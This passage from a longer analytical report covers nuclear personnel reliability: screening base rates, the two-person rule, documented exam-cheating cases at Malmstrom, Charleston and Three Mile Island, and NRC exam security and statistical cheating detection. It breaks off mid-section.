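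Even a fairly accurate test works badly when the problem it screens for is rare. This would have limited the value of testing everyone more thoroughly, an obvious reform after Bangor. Abrams had already recommended standard psychological tests and an interview to assess each candidate's emotional stability.

The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) gives an example. Suppose a government agency gives a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the test is set to catch 80 percent of spies, it will catch eight and miss two. If it also wrongly flags 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees, about 1,598 innocent people will fail. Only eight of the roughly 1,606 people who fail will be spies, or about one in 200.

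The result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that someone who fails the test is a spy:

P(spy | fails) = (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005

A spy is five times as likely to fail the test as a loyal employee, so failing raises the chance that a person is a spy from one in 1,000 to one in 200. This might justify a closer look, but it would be a terrible reason to fire someone.

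The agency could make the test harder to fail. At some settings it might flag only 40 loyal employees but catch only two of the ten spies. If the test still caught eight spies, it would have to flag fewer than eight of the 9,990 loyal employees, a false alarm rate below 0.08 percent, for spies to be the majority of those flagged.

The same test does much better with a common problem:

| Share of people with the problem | Correctly flagged out of 10,000 | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person has it |
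|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,584 | 5% |
| 3% | 240 | 1,552 | 13% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,440 | 36% |

This is why it makes sense to screen for heavy drinking but not for a tendency to commit murder. A laboratory can also confirm a positive drug test with a second, more accurate method. Repeating a polygraph is much less useful, since an employee who is nervous the first time will probably be nervous again.

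The National Research Council's review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), warns that an agency might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to catch a few threats. The alternative is to investigate everyone who fails, which is slow and expensive. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) reports the review's conclusion that the government shouldn't rely on polygraphs to screen employees. Polygraphs do considerably better than chance when investigators ask about a specific crime, but screening questions are vaguer. Spies can also learn to beat the test.

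Supporters of polygraphs reply that fear of the test deters some spies and leads others to confess. That may be true even if the machine is inaccurate. But a pass can give false reassurance. In the example, two spies are among the 8,394 people who pass, and the agency may watch them less closely than it would have without the test.

The same arithmetic applies to the PRP's other methods. Debt, divorce and a bad temper are far more common than sabotage, so almost no one with these problems is a saboteur. A commander who decertified everyone who had them would lose many good people and still miss saboteurs who have none of these problems. The Defense Department's approach of weighing each case and allowing for suspension is better, though it depends on the commander's judgement.

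### People who hide their problems

The main criticism of these programmes is that they discourage people from getting help. Operators who tell a doctor about depression may lose their jobs, so saying nothing is safer for their careers. Those who stay silent remain on duty untreated, and the certifying body has no record of a problem.

The evidence is strongest for airline pilots, who need a medical certificate to fly. In 2022 William Hoffman and colleagues published a survey of 3,765 pilots, 56 percent of whom said they had avoided health care for fear of losing their certificate. About 27 percent said they had misreported or withheld something on a health questionnaire. In an anonymous survey that Alexander Wu and colleagues published in 2016, about 13 percent of 1,848 airline pilots met the threshold for depression, and 4 percent reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. Pilots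 with health problems may have been more likely to answer either survey, so the true figures could be lower.

In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for him two weeks earlier, but neither the doctor nor the co-pilot had told the airline.

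The evidence for missile crews is less direct and mostly concerns what used to happen when they saw a doctor. Before the reforms that began in 2014, inspectors read hundreds of medical and personnel files and could mark a unit down for certifying someone wrongly, even if that person had done the job without trouble. Units protected themselves by adding their own rules. According to GAO, some suspended people for every off-base medical appointment, whether or not it could affect their reliability. A missileer who wanted to see an outside therapist would have known that colleagues would notice the absence and have to cover it. This must have discouraged some people, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

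Strict rules can therefore leave more unfit people on duty than lenient ones. Suppose 100 operators become depressed. If admitting it ends a career, perhaps 20 will seek help and 80 will keep working untreated. If admitting it means three months away from the controls, perhaps 70 will seek help and 30 won't. Even if seven of those 70 return to duty too early, the lenient rule leaves 37 unfit people at work instead of 80. These numbers are invented, but the lenient rule leaves fewer unfit people on duty whenever the extra people it brings to treatment outnumber those it returns too soon.

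### Making it safer to ask for help

The Defense Department has moved in this direction. Its 2015 manual dropped temporary decertification, which commanders had been required to use as soon as they received information that appeared to justify removing someone. A commander can now suspend someone for an illness or a family crisis without starting decertification. Many problems pass or turn out not to matter. In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards who had lost PRP certification or failed to get it, and GAO reports that 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, were able to regain eligibility.

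Suspension still carries some stigma, because a person's supervisor learns the reason and crewmates can see who is missing from the roster. The department gives more privacy to people who confidentially report a sexual assault. If the assault affects their work, the medical adviser can tell the commander to suspend them without saying why. For other kinds of trauma, the adviser keeps the event private but must disclose the diagnosis and treatment. The department could extend the more private arrangement to all short-term mental health care, but commanders would then have to trust the adviser's judgement about when the person can return.

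Aviation authorities have made similar changes. Since 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration has allowed pilots to fly while taking certain antidepressants, once they have been stable on them for long enough. European airlines have had to offer pilots a support programme since 2021. Pilots can talk in confidence to trained colleagues, who usually pass on a name only if there is a serious risk to safety. A colleague is easier to approach than an aviation doctor and can help a pilot find treatment early. The programmes keep few records to protect confidentiality, so their effectiveness is hard to measure.

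The other major reform returned PRP decisions to commanders. The Air Force announced changes to its program in February 2014, and in *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) a colonel describes certifying officials as constantly assessing their people. Two Defense Department reviews later that year found that units were running the program to satisfy inspectors, some of whom had criticised forms for having the wrong colour of ink. Since 2015 the department's rules have made the commander solely accountable for deciding who is fit for duty. Inspectors now mostly ask staff how they would handle a problem, and Air Force inspectors open the files only if the answers are poor. Officials at one missile or bomber wing told GAO that people now felt more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes, which is encouraging, although officials have an interest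 in saying so.

Commanders know their people better than an inspector working from a file does, and they can treat a physical injury differently from a mental breakdown. But they also have to fill shifts. Abrams warned in 1991 that commanders who were short of staff might use unstable people for short periods, and he objected that commanders, not physicians, made the final decision. The reforms worsened this conflict of interest in exchange for more honesty. That is probably worthwhile for common, treatable conditions such as depression. For rarer and more dangerous ones, such as psychosis, the medical adviser should be able to keep someone off duty even if the commander disagrees.

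### Two people at the controls

Since no screen can reliably identify the rare dangerous person, the armed forces also limit what any one person can do. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or its critical components, and each must know enough to recognise if the other does something wrong. A guard who doesn't understand the equipment can't serve as the second person for a technician working on it.

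Two crews must agree to a missile launch, and any other launch centre in the squadron could also send a command to stop it, according to Abrams.

Suppose one officer in 100 would misuse a weapon and nobody knows which. If the Air Force pairs officers at random, one crew in 10,000 will have two such officers. Launching a missile takes two crews acting together, and the chance that both are made up entirely of dangerous officers is one in 100 million. The Air force can therefore reduce the risk without predicting anyone's behaviour or removing anyone innocent.

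The calculation assumes that the officers act independently, which they won't if one can persuade or threaten the other. Suppose a dangerous officer has a 10 percent chance of winning over an honest partner. About 2 percent of crews have exactly one dangerous member, so both officers would take part in about 0.2 percent of crews, or about one in 480, which is 21 times as many as before. A junior officer may also go along with a senior one out of habit, and a tired partner may not be watching.

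Collusion is a bigger danger when a whole crew lives and works together. Abrams pointed out that submarines in 1991 had no electronic locks on their missiles, so a determined crew could have launched them without permission and the Navy couldn't have stopped it. Former launch officers have said that under the later procedure, the firing key is in a safe on board and the combination arrives with the launch order, so someone outside the submarine has to take part. According to Abrams, China relied instead on delay, keeping warheads off its missiles so that a crew would have needed about two hours to launch.

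A two-person rule also has to suit the job. After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would go in whenever a pilot left. The following year they let airlines decide whether to keep the practice. An attendant can open the door for the other pilot but may not recognise a dangerous change to the controls in time.

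Vetting and the two-person rule work best together, because vetting lowers the chance that both members of a pair are dangerous. The Defense Department, for example, lets people start some PRP jobs before their background investigations are complete, but never pairs two such people. Deciding how long partners should stay together is harder, because people who have worked together for months are more likely to notice that something is wrong with their partner but also more likely to keep quiet about it.

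## Three cases of exam cheating

Investigators have documented in unusual detail how three groups of American nuclear operators cheated: missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, reactor instructors at the Navy's training site in Charleston, and operators at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. In each place, people who knew about cheating kept it from the body that certified the operators.

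### Malmstrom: answers by text message

The Malmstrom missileers cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. They shared answers to the test on emergency war orders, the messages that direct crews to target and launch missiles, according to *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014).

Investigators called the four junior officers at the centre of the exchange "librarians". The four texted answers to other officers. One text included a photograph of a classified answer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* reports that one officer allegedly texted answers to 16 others in the autumn of 2013.

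The Air Force first dated the cheating to August and September 2013. After searching the phones more closely, investigators found signs of it from November 2011 to November 2013. It may have begun earlier, since the phones wouldn't record answers people shared in conversation or on paper.

The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident during a drug inquiry. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the inquiry began with two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California, whose phones led investigators to 11 officers at six other bases. Two of the 11 were at Malmstrom, though Lieutenant General Wilson put the number of missileers there at three. Investigators searched the missileers' phones for evidence about drugs and found test material. The Air Force's own investigators acknowledged in their final report that the cheating might never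 have been uncovered without the drug inquiry, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*.

### How many officers took part

The published counts differ because they come from different dates and measure different things:

| Officers | Date in 2014 | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 15 January | Officers implicated when the Air Force announced the cheating |
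| 92 | Late January | Officers under investigation for cheating, or for knowing about it and saying nothing |
| 88 | February | Cases that a team under Lieutenant General Mike Holmes reviewed |
| 79 | February | Cases among the 88 in which the team confirmed misconduct |
| 100 | 27 March | Everyone who had come under suspicion, including nine officers whom investigators cleared |
| 91 | 27 March | The 100 minus the nine cleared officers, or the 100 minus nine cases that criminal investigators kept |
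| 82 | 27 March | The 100 minus both groups of nine |

The first figure comes from Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*, and the second from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Taking Action*. The most confusing figure is 91, which Wilson used for the cases that commanders would handle and the Washington Examiner used for the officers implicated in cheating. The two totals match only because the Air Force's criminal investigators happened to keep nine cases, the same number that Holmes's team dismissed. The 82 were the officers facing discipline from their commanders, three more than the 79 because commanders took on three more cases after the team had finished.

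Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79 by what each officer did:

| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and didn't report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for information but didn't get it | 3 |

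In total, 67 officers received test material and 32 sent it. Some of the 30 in the first row may not have asked for the information or used it, so the number who used a shared answer on a test could be well below 67. Wilson said a few officers had cheated once and a few might have done it many times. The 79 officers made up about 40 percent of the base's 190 to 200 launch officers.

### Why they cheated on tests they could pass

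Adam Lowther, one of the seven investigators on Holmes's team, agrees with Wilson that the officers didn't need help to pass. His *A year later* (2015) says that none of them cheated to pass. They wanted scores of 100 percent, which would help their careers and protect them from punishment in a force that expected everyone to be perfect. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James told reporters at the U.S. Air Force briefing in March that the scores had sometimes been the only difference between officers who were promoted and those who weren't. Even an officer who knew 98 percent of the material would have missed a perfect score on nearly half the tests.

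The evidence doesn't fully support Lowther's "none." The four librarians got lawyers at the outset, so the team never interviewed them. Officers facing punishment also have good reason to present themselves as perfectionists rather than as people who couldn't understand a launch order. Only a fresh test could settle the question, and the Air Force gave one to the whole missile force in January.

Holmes's team also blamed the commanders for demanding perfect scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short. To a young officer, this blurred the difference between helping a colleague study and giving away the answers. The team also found evidence that instructors at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where missileers train before their first assignment, had conditioned students to expect help.

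In the team's survey of missile officers, 60.2 percent agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behaviour. Another 10.4 percent didn't answer, which the investigators considered high. One crew member told them that the squadron's leadership "was just another generation of cheaters."

Yet the team concluded that no commander had taken part in the cheating at Malmstrom or known about its specific forms. Both findings could be true, because a commander might know that crews worked on tests together without knowing that four officers were texting out the answers. The survey also measures only what officers believed about their leaders, and some of them had an interest in spreading the blame. But so many officers are unlikely to have been completely wrong about people they worked with every week.

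Lowther traces the pressure to the end of the Cold War. The Air Force cut staff from missile squadrons for years, including the mid-level officers who would have guided the lieutenants. Overworked crews made mistakes. After serious incidents in 2007 and 2008, the Air Force made inspections much harder and published the results, which put more pressure on the crews, but it didn't add people to help them. His account is plausible, and many current and former officers told him that the inspections helped motivate the cheating. But the cuts affected every missile base, so they can't explain why investigators found cheating at only one.

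### Was it only Malmstrom?

Reporters at the March briefing doubted that the cheating was confined to Malmstrom. They asked why a culture of perfection would have caused cheating there but not at the other two missile bases. One asked whether the Air Force had done any forensic analysis at those two bases, as it had at Malmstrom.

Wilson replied that Holmes's team had visited every missile base and spoken to leaders and focus groups. The Air Force had also asked every missile crew member about "potentially disqualifying information", the Personnel Reliability Program's term for anything that might make a person unfit for nuclear duty. Nobody outside Malmstrom reported any. Investigators hadn't searched phones at the other bases because no evidence pointed there, and Wilson said the officers had rights. He added that if the four librarians had served somewhere else, the scandal might have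 happened there.

The lack of confessions at other bases is weak evidence that officers there didn't cheat. Malmstrom's officers had the same duty to report cheating, and none had done so in two years. An officer at another base who admitted cheating in February 2014 would have done so in the middle of a scandal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought there was a 50 percent chance of cheating at another base, and that questioning people there would have a 20 percent chance of producing an admission if cheating had occurred. If nobody admitted to cheating, that person should lower the estimate only to about 44 percent. If the questioning had a 50 percent chance of working, the estimate should fall to 33 percent.

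There is some reason to prefer the second figure. News of the Malmstrom scandal prompted a sailor in Charleston to report a different group of cheaters within three weeks, and missileers at the other two bases had heard the same news and were also asked directly. But Wilson's evidence doesn't rule out cheating at those bases, and the Air Force would have learned much more by searching a few phones.

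### Charleston: a stolen file that stayed useful

The Charleston sailors cheated on the written exam for engineering watch supervisor, one of the watch stations on a training reactor. They were senior enlisted sailors who had served in the fleet and were qualifying as instructors. All of them worked on one of the site's two converted submarines, according to *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014).

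Someone took a master file of exams and answers from a Navy computer some time before 2007, and Bradley dates the theft to between 2004 and 2006. According to *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014), the cheaters called the material the "Pencil Files" and passed it around by personal email, compact disc and thumb drive. It contained all 600 answers to five versions of the exam. Investigators questioned four people who might have known where it came from. Three denied involvement and the fourth asked for a lawyer, so the Navy never found out who took it.

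The cheaters also told candidates which version to expect by passing on a "Pencil Number". Courthouse News reports that some staff learned through their jobs which version was coming up. If the versions were equally long, knowing the version cut the number of answers to memorise from 600 to about 120. A careful candidate might have worked out the version without help, because the Navy used the five versions in a predictable order.

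The file remained useful for at least seven years because the Navy barely changed the questions after 2004, although its written rules required frequent changes. If it had replaced a random third of the questions every year, only about 30 percent of the stolen answers would still have been usable after three years, and about 6 percent after seven.

The Navy first estimated that 20 to 30 sailors had been involved, but investigators eventually implicated 78. Admiral Richardson, the director of Naval Reactors, punished 36 of them, though he suspended the punishment of two who had played a small part. He cleared 32. The other ten, whom he called the ringleaders because they had supplied the answers and the tips, were still under criminal investigation in August 2014. If Richardson cleared 32 of the sailors, the Courthouse News report that all 78 had cheated can't be right.

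When Richardson met the accused sailors one by one, he heard two explanations repeatedly. They had thought there was little risk of getting caught, and the site's roughly 300 instructors worked under a lot of stress. Burns doesn't mention any pressure for perfect scores. The Charleston sailors seem to have used the answers to save time on an exam they had to pass for the job.

The Navy's investigators didn't find that commanders had deliberately ignored the cheating. The executive officer who approved the exams was unaware of it and had been in the job for only a small part of the seven years. But even without knowing about a stolen file, he and his predecessors could have compared one year's exams with the next and seen that the questions weren't changing.

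Richardson said he had initially doubted that the problem was confined to one unit. He came to believe that it was after investigators, helped by representatives of the fleet's home ports, conducted more than 950 interviews with over 800 people. The search was more convincing than the Air Force's, but it still relied mostly on what people were willing to say.

The Navy had already had a warning in 2010, when it discovered a cheating ring on the submarine USS *Memphis*. The submarine lost about 10 percent of its crew to disciplinary measures, according to the Press Herald. A later complaint alleged that cheating was pervasive in the submarine force. The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'* reported in 2012 that Navy investigators had found the claim unsubstantiated. By then the Charleston sailors had been cheating for about five years. The investigators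 may have been right about the submarines they looked at, but their finding was no reason to worry less about reactor exams elsewhere.

### The sailor who reported it

The cheating ended in February 2014, when a sailor offered exam answers to a colleague who was trying to qualify, and the colleague reported it. In *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School*, Richardson initially explained that the colleague had recognised that cheating was wrong.

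The later investigation gives a less flattering reason. The sailor had hesitated at first because he thought the cheating was widespread. According to the investigators' report, which Bradley quotes, the news about Malmstrom made him more worried about getting caught, and this worry finally outweighed what his peers were doing. The two accounts are compatible, since someone may know something is wrong long before acting on it.

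A drug inquiry that began in California exposed the first 2014 scandal directly, and news coverage of that scandal led to the exposure of the second. The Air Force and the Navy both tested people constantly, but neither discovered the cheating from the tests.

### Three Mile Island: a take-home exam and a licensing exam

The first case at Three Mile Island involved the operations supervisor for Unit 2, the reactor that partly melted in March 1979. Later that year, he asked a subordinate to write answers to some technical questions, then submitted them as his own on a take-home requalification exam. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records, the subordinate apparently didn't know the answers were for an exam.

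The plant's operating company, Metropolitan Edison, found out in July 1979. It made the supervisor redo the work and may have suspended him for a week without pay, but it didn't tell the NRC. It then applied to renew his senior operator's licence, and the NRC granted the renewal partly because he had completed the company's assignments. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-69* (1985) reports that a federal court found him guilty of two felonies in November 1984 for submitting work that someone else had largely done.

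The supervisor passed when he had to do the exam himself. This suggests he had cheated to save effort and not because he couldn't answer the questions, although by then he had also seen someone else's answers. A take-home exam made cheating easy, since nobody was watching and his staff were used to answering his technical questions.

In the second case, candidates for licences at Unit 1, the undamaged reactor, cheated on the NRC's own written licensing exam in April 1981. The NRC also found that people at the plant had cheated on the company's quizzes and mock exams. At the time, the company wanted to restart Unit 1, and the NRC was holding hearings on whether the company was competent to run a reactor.

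In August 1981, Dircks sent the commissioners the staff's report on the cheating (*Three Mile Island Nuclear Generating Station, Unit 1*, 1981). Two weeks later the licensing board, the panel of judges handling the case, ruled in favour of restart on other management issues. It left the question of the operators' quality open because of the cheating, according to its NRC decision of July 1982.

The board reopened the hearings and appointed a special master, Judge Gary Milhollin, to hear the evidence. Milhollin found fault with Unit 1's operations manager as well as the candidates. He concluded that the manager had acted improperly by keeping the NRC's proctor out of the exam room and by widening the range of answers that graders would accept. The board disagreed. In an NRC order of May 1982, it pointed out that nobody in the case had asked Milhollin to find against the manager. That is a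 fair procedural point, but it doesn't show that Milhollin was wrong about the facts. Opponents of the restart continued to argue that the cheating was far more widespread than the board accepted.

In its final decision on the cheating, the board found that the integrity of the training and testing programme had failed, but it still resolved the issue in favour of restart (NRC, *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating*).

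### Why colleagues kept quiet

At Charleston, investigators found that 32 people on the training ship knew about the scheme. Seven of them told investigators they had kept quiet for fear of repercussions. Richardson also cleared 32 people, but they weren't necessarily the same 32.

Suppose ten people at Charleston knew about the cheating at any given time, and each decided independently whether to report it. The secret would have had a 50 percent chance of lasting seven years only if each person's chance of reporting it in a given year was about 1 percent. So either people were very reluctant to report it, or they weren't deciding independently.

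They probably weren't. The sailor who finally reported the cheating had hesitated because it seemed so common, and others may have reasoned the same way. As more people learn of a secret, it can become less likely to be reported, because when nobody objects, a newcomer can easily conclude that the leaders already know, that it isn't serious, or that anyone who complains will have no allies.

Of the 79 Malmstrom officers, only five had known about the cheating without sending, receiving or asking for material. Any of the others would have had to confess to report a friend. Sending someone an answer therefore gave that person a reason to keep quiet, even if they hadn't asked for it. The number of bystanders was probably higher than five, because someone who only overheard a conversation would have left no trace on a phone.

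Secretary James said that things could have been very different "if one person had spoken up". She was right, but an officer considering speaking up in 2012 had little reason to expect that it would be welcome. If squadron leaders already knew about improper help, as most officers in the survey believed, a report would have told them something they had chosen to ignore. At Three Mile Island, managers learned about the supervisor's cheating and kept it from the NRC.

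### Pressure or a few bad actors?

Air Force leaders blamed the Malmstrom cheating on a culture that demanded perfection, but Wilson also said it probably wouldn't have happened without the librarians. Three of the four librarians were under investigation for illegal drug use, which made it easier to see them as unusually dishonest. A *New York Times* reporter at the briefing said she found the two explanations hard to reconcile.

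They fit together if the pressure created a demand for answers and the librarians met it. But that makes it harder to believe that Malmstrom was the only base affected. Suppose only one missileer in 200 at the other two bases would have been willing to supply answers, a quarter of the proportion at Malmstrom. If each base had 200 missileers, the chance that neither had such a person would be only about 13 percent. Malmstrom may have been unusual, and a willing supplier also needs access to the answers. Still, if the culture was the same everywhere, the other bases must have been quite lucky for Wilson's theory to be right.

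The theory also overstates the librarians' role. Thirty-two of the 79 officers sent test material to someone, and at least 28 of them were not among the four librarians. About three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, argued that such junior officers had probably adopted habits they found when they arrived.

The Charleston case is even stronger evidence against blaming a few individuals. Sailors usually move to a new posting every few years, so most of those using the file in 2007 had probably left by 2014. New arrivals kept the scheme going, so it didn't depend on whoever had stolen the file. The ten alleged ringleaders may have been more to blame than the others, but somebody would have had to replace them as they left.

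Pressure doesn't fully explain the cheating at Charleston either. Instructors on both training ships had demanding jobs, but investigators found cheating on only one. The obvious difference is that the sailors on that ship had the file. Most of them might never have stolen an exam themselves, but they used one when a colleague offered it and the risk seemed small.

The bad-actor explanation best fits the supervisor at Three Mile Island, who used his authority over a subordinate to get the answers. Even in that case, it doesn't explain why the company kept quiet, or why other people at the plant cheated on the licensing exam, the quizzes and the mock exams. The pressure also differed. Missileers wanted perfect scores on tests they could already pass, while the Charleston sailors and the Unit 1 candidates needed to qualify.

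Many people therefore wanted the answers because they were under pressure, and a few bolder people first got them out. But that doesn't explain why the cheating lasted. It lasted at both Charleston and Malmstrom because colleagues had more to lose by reporting it than by joining in, and at Charleston also because the exam hardly changed.

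## Securing exams and detecting cheating

An exam can leak without anyone meaning to cheat, so the NRC's main rule on exam security, 10 CFR 55.49, covers accidents as well as deliberate cheating. According to the text in FindLaw's *Integrity of examinations and tests*, an exam is compromised if any activity, "regardless of intent", affected its fair and consistent administration, or would have if it had gone undetected. The rule applies to applicants, operators and plants, and covers every stage from preparing the exam to grading it. An exam writer who leaves a draft in a photocopier can therefore break the same rule as one who sells it, though the NRC treats deliberate violations more severely.

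The NRC clarified the rule when it permanently allowed plants to write their own exams. It had tried this on 102 exams between October 1995 and June 1998, and the number of security incidents suggested that people thought the rule covered only the exam room. In *Initial Licensed Operator Examination Requirements* (1999), the NRC accepted that incidents and undetected leaks might become more common, but it was confident that its safeguards would control the risk.

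The NRC's *Integrity of Operator Licensing Examinations* (1998) describes some of the incidents:

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| Clerical staff found pages of a written exam in a photocopier | Exam cancelled |
| The script for a practical task came out of a printer outside the exam preparation area | Task replaced, exam delayed |
| An instructor passed a locked door and a warning sign and spent five minutes in the simulator booth during a trial run | Scenario replaced |
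| A proctor answered candidates' guesses about a scenario in the negative | All the scenarios replaced |
| One author wrote nearly identical exams for two plants | Shared material replaced |

The proctor was trying not to confirm anything, but ruling out a scenario also gives candidates information. If three of six equally likely scenarios will appear, each has a 50 percent chance. Ruling one out raises the chance for each of the others to 60 percent.

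### Who may know the questions

Plant staff must sign a security agreement before they learn any details of a licensing exam. They promise not to reveal the contents to anyone the NRC hasn't authorised, and not to teach, evaluate or give feedback to the candidates until the exam is over. They must also report any sign of a leak. After the exam, they sign again to confirm that, as far as they know, they kept their promises.

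The ban on teaching exists because even an honest instructor who has seen the exam may end up teaching the questions. The NRC applies the ban strictly. For example, an operator who has seen the exam can't supervise a candidate on an ordinary shift, though a manager who has seen it may still talk to a candidate about bad behaviour in class. Plants have complained that they need extra staff because of the ban.

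Many people can know part of an exam. The NRC's *2013 Braidwood Station Initial License Examination Administrative Files* include agreements with more than 20 signatures, some from IT staff, for an exam that 13 candidates took. If 25 people each have a 1 percent chance of accidentally leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is about 22 percent. The NRC doesn't limit the number of signatures, but it advises plants to show people only the parts of the exam they need.

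The agency expects plants to take reasonable care but not to defend an exam against deliberate attacks such as hacking. For example, if someone could get into the exam room unseen by climbing above removable ceiling tiles, the exam writers should probably lock the papers in a cabinet at night. This standard is reasonable for a plant that assembles a new exam for each class, because a stolen copy soon loses most of its value. It would have been too weak for Charleston, where the stolen answers stayed useful for at least seven years.

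### Leaks from routine work

The Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska gave some operators an advantage on their written requalification exams in June and July 2000 by having them try out similar questions first. Operators took the exams in weekly groups. To find unclear or faulty questions, the plant had some of them try out at least half of the next week's exam the day before they took their own. No question appeared on both exams, but many were similar. Operators could use reference books, so someone who had looked up an answer during the trial knew where to find a similar one the next day.

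The plant argued that the results were still valid because every question was new or significantly changed and the scores looked normal. In *EA-01-298* (2002), a letter to the plant's owner, the NRC replied that normal scores couldn't establish that the results were valid, because the exam was harder than earlier ones and the training had improved. It had found several cases in which crews did better on a question if they had just tried out a similar one. At least one operator also thought he had gained an advantage.

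The two sides then disagreed about how to regrade the exams. Suppose an operator got 33 of 40 questions right, or 82.5 percent. The operator had tried out questions similar to ten of the 40, and got eight of those ten right.

| Questions removed | New score | Result with a pass mark of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 25 of 30, or 83.3% | Pass |
| Only the eight right answers | 25 of 32, or 78.1% | Fail |

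When the plant removed all the affected questions, nobody else failed. When it removed only the affected questions that each operator had answered correctly, as the NRC asked, two more operators failed. The NRC preferred this method because a wrong answer still showed that the operator didn't know the subject, while a right answer might have come from the recent practice.

The NRC's method lowers the score of nearly everyone who answered an affected question correctly, including people who already knew the answer. It shows that the plant no longer had good evidence that the two operators were competent, which is reason enough to retest them, but it doesn't show that they were incompetent. The plant's training staff had noticed the problem in July 2000, but the plant didn't change its practice and kept no record of who had tried out which questions.

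The NRC gave Cooper a White finding, which means the problem had low to moderate importance to safety. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists another White finding, issued in March 2007, for an activity that had compromised an annual simulator exam at Nine Mile Point 1 in New York. Under NRC guidance, a weak requalification programme can lead to a White finding even if no operator has made a serious mistake at the plant, because the weakness makes such a mistake more likely.

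### Proctors and supervisors who help

An exam shows little about people's competence if the proctor gives away the answers. The NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station* (2021) describes a proctor at a plant in Mississippi who deliberately helped six engineering staff with qualification tests between November 2016 and July 2019. Proctors there may clarify a question but not explain terms. The proctor drew on a whiteboard and gave verbal hints about which answers to choose. The NRC considered a $150,000 fine but didn't impose it, because the plant had found and corrected the problem itself.

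Grand Gulf had already had a similar case. The NRC announced in March 2018 that Entergy, which runs the plant, had agreed to set up programmes against wilful misconduct at all seven of its operating nuclear plants, partly because a Grand Gulf proctor had deliberately helped trainees (NRC, 2018). The coaching in the 2021 notice continued for 16 months after that announcement. The NRC also investigated whether contractors at the plant had knowingly accepted a proctor's help, but it took no action, according to its *Closure of Investigation (OI 4-2017-040)* (2018). Candidates can easily say they thought a hint was an ordinary clarification.

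In August 2018, a proctor at River Bend, an Entergy plant in Louisiana, thought he had lost some pages of a completed exam. He made an unauthorised copy, filled in answers for the examinee and submitted it. NRC (2021) proposed a $150,000 fine for this and two unrelated violations. The proctor seems to have been hiding a mistake rather than helping the examinee, but the plant still ended up with a false result.

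The cheating at Shearon Harris in North Carolina was more systematic. In September 2005, two supervisors of the plant's security guards handed out answer keys with the annual written tests, and a third reworded questions to give away the answers. All three worked for Securitas, a security contractor, and admitted what they had done, according to Electricity Forum's *Shearon Harris gave answers to tests*. The NRC concluded that numerous guards "were not tested or qualified as required," INDY Week reported.

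The guards thought Securitas was too short of staff to lose anyone who failed, according to Facing South's *Progress Energy fined for nuke security violations* (2007). If so, the supervisors who ran the tests had a reason to let guards pass, because they also had to fill the shifts. One guard took his concerns to two campaign groups after the NRC reportedly ignored him. A state investigator later interviewed 105 current and former guards and also found evidence of cheating on the annual test, according to INDY Week.

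The plant's owner, Progress Energy, retested every guard in January 2006. It used training staff instead of supervisors as proctors and kept that arrangement. The NRC eventually fined the company $65,000, according to NC WARN (2007), one of the groups that filed the complaint. Using independent proctors is probably the cheapest of these safeguards, because the plant needs a proctor anyway.

### Comparing candidates' answers

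Some kinds of cheating leave statistical traces in the test results. If one candidate copies from another, their answers will match more often than if they had worked independently. Matching wrong answers are the most revealing, because two people who know the subject will often choose the same right answer without copying, but they have less reason to choose the same wrong one.

A common measure is omega, which James Wollack, an American testing specialist, introduced in 1997:

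ω = (*M* − *E*) / *S*

Here *M* is the number of questions on which the suspected copier gave the same answer as the other candidate, and *E* is the number of matches expected by chance. To find *E*, an analyst estimates, for each question, the probability *p* that someone of the suspect's ability would choose the other candidate's answer, then adds up these probabilities. *S* is the standard deviation, the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*). In Wollack's simulations, omega kept false alarms close to the rate he had chosen, while an older index flagged too many innocent pairs.

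Suppose a candidate suspected of copying normally gets 80 percent of questions right, and the other candidate got 60 right and 15 wrong on a 75-question exam. Working independently, the suspect would have an 80 percent chance of matching each right answer and, say, a 10 percent chance of matching each wrong one. The expected number of matches is 60 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.1 = 49.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. If the two candidates match on 62 questions, omega, the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is about 3.8. Only about one innocent pair in 13,000 would match that closely.

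The strength of this evidence depends on how many pairs the analyst compared. Among 190 candidates there are 190 × 189 / 2 = 17,955 pairs, so an analyst who compares them all should expect one or two innocent pairs to match this closely. The next table shows the effect of different thresholds, assuming all the candidates are like the two in the example. The last column is the chance of catching someone who copies 30 of the 75 answers.

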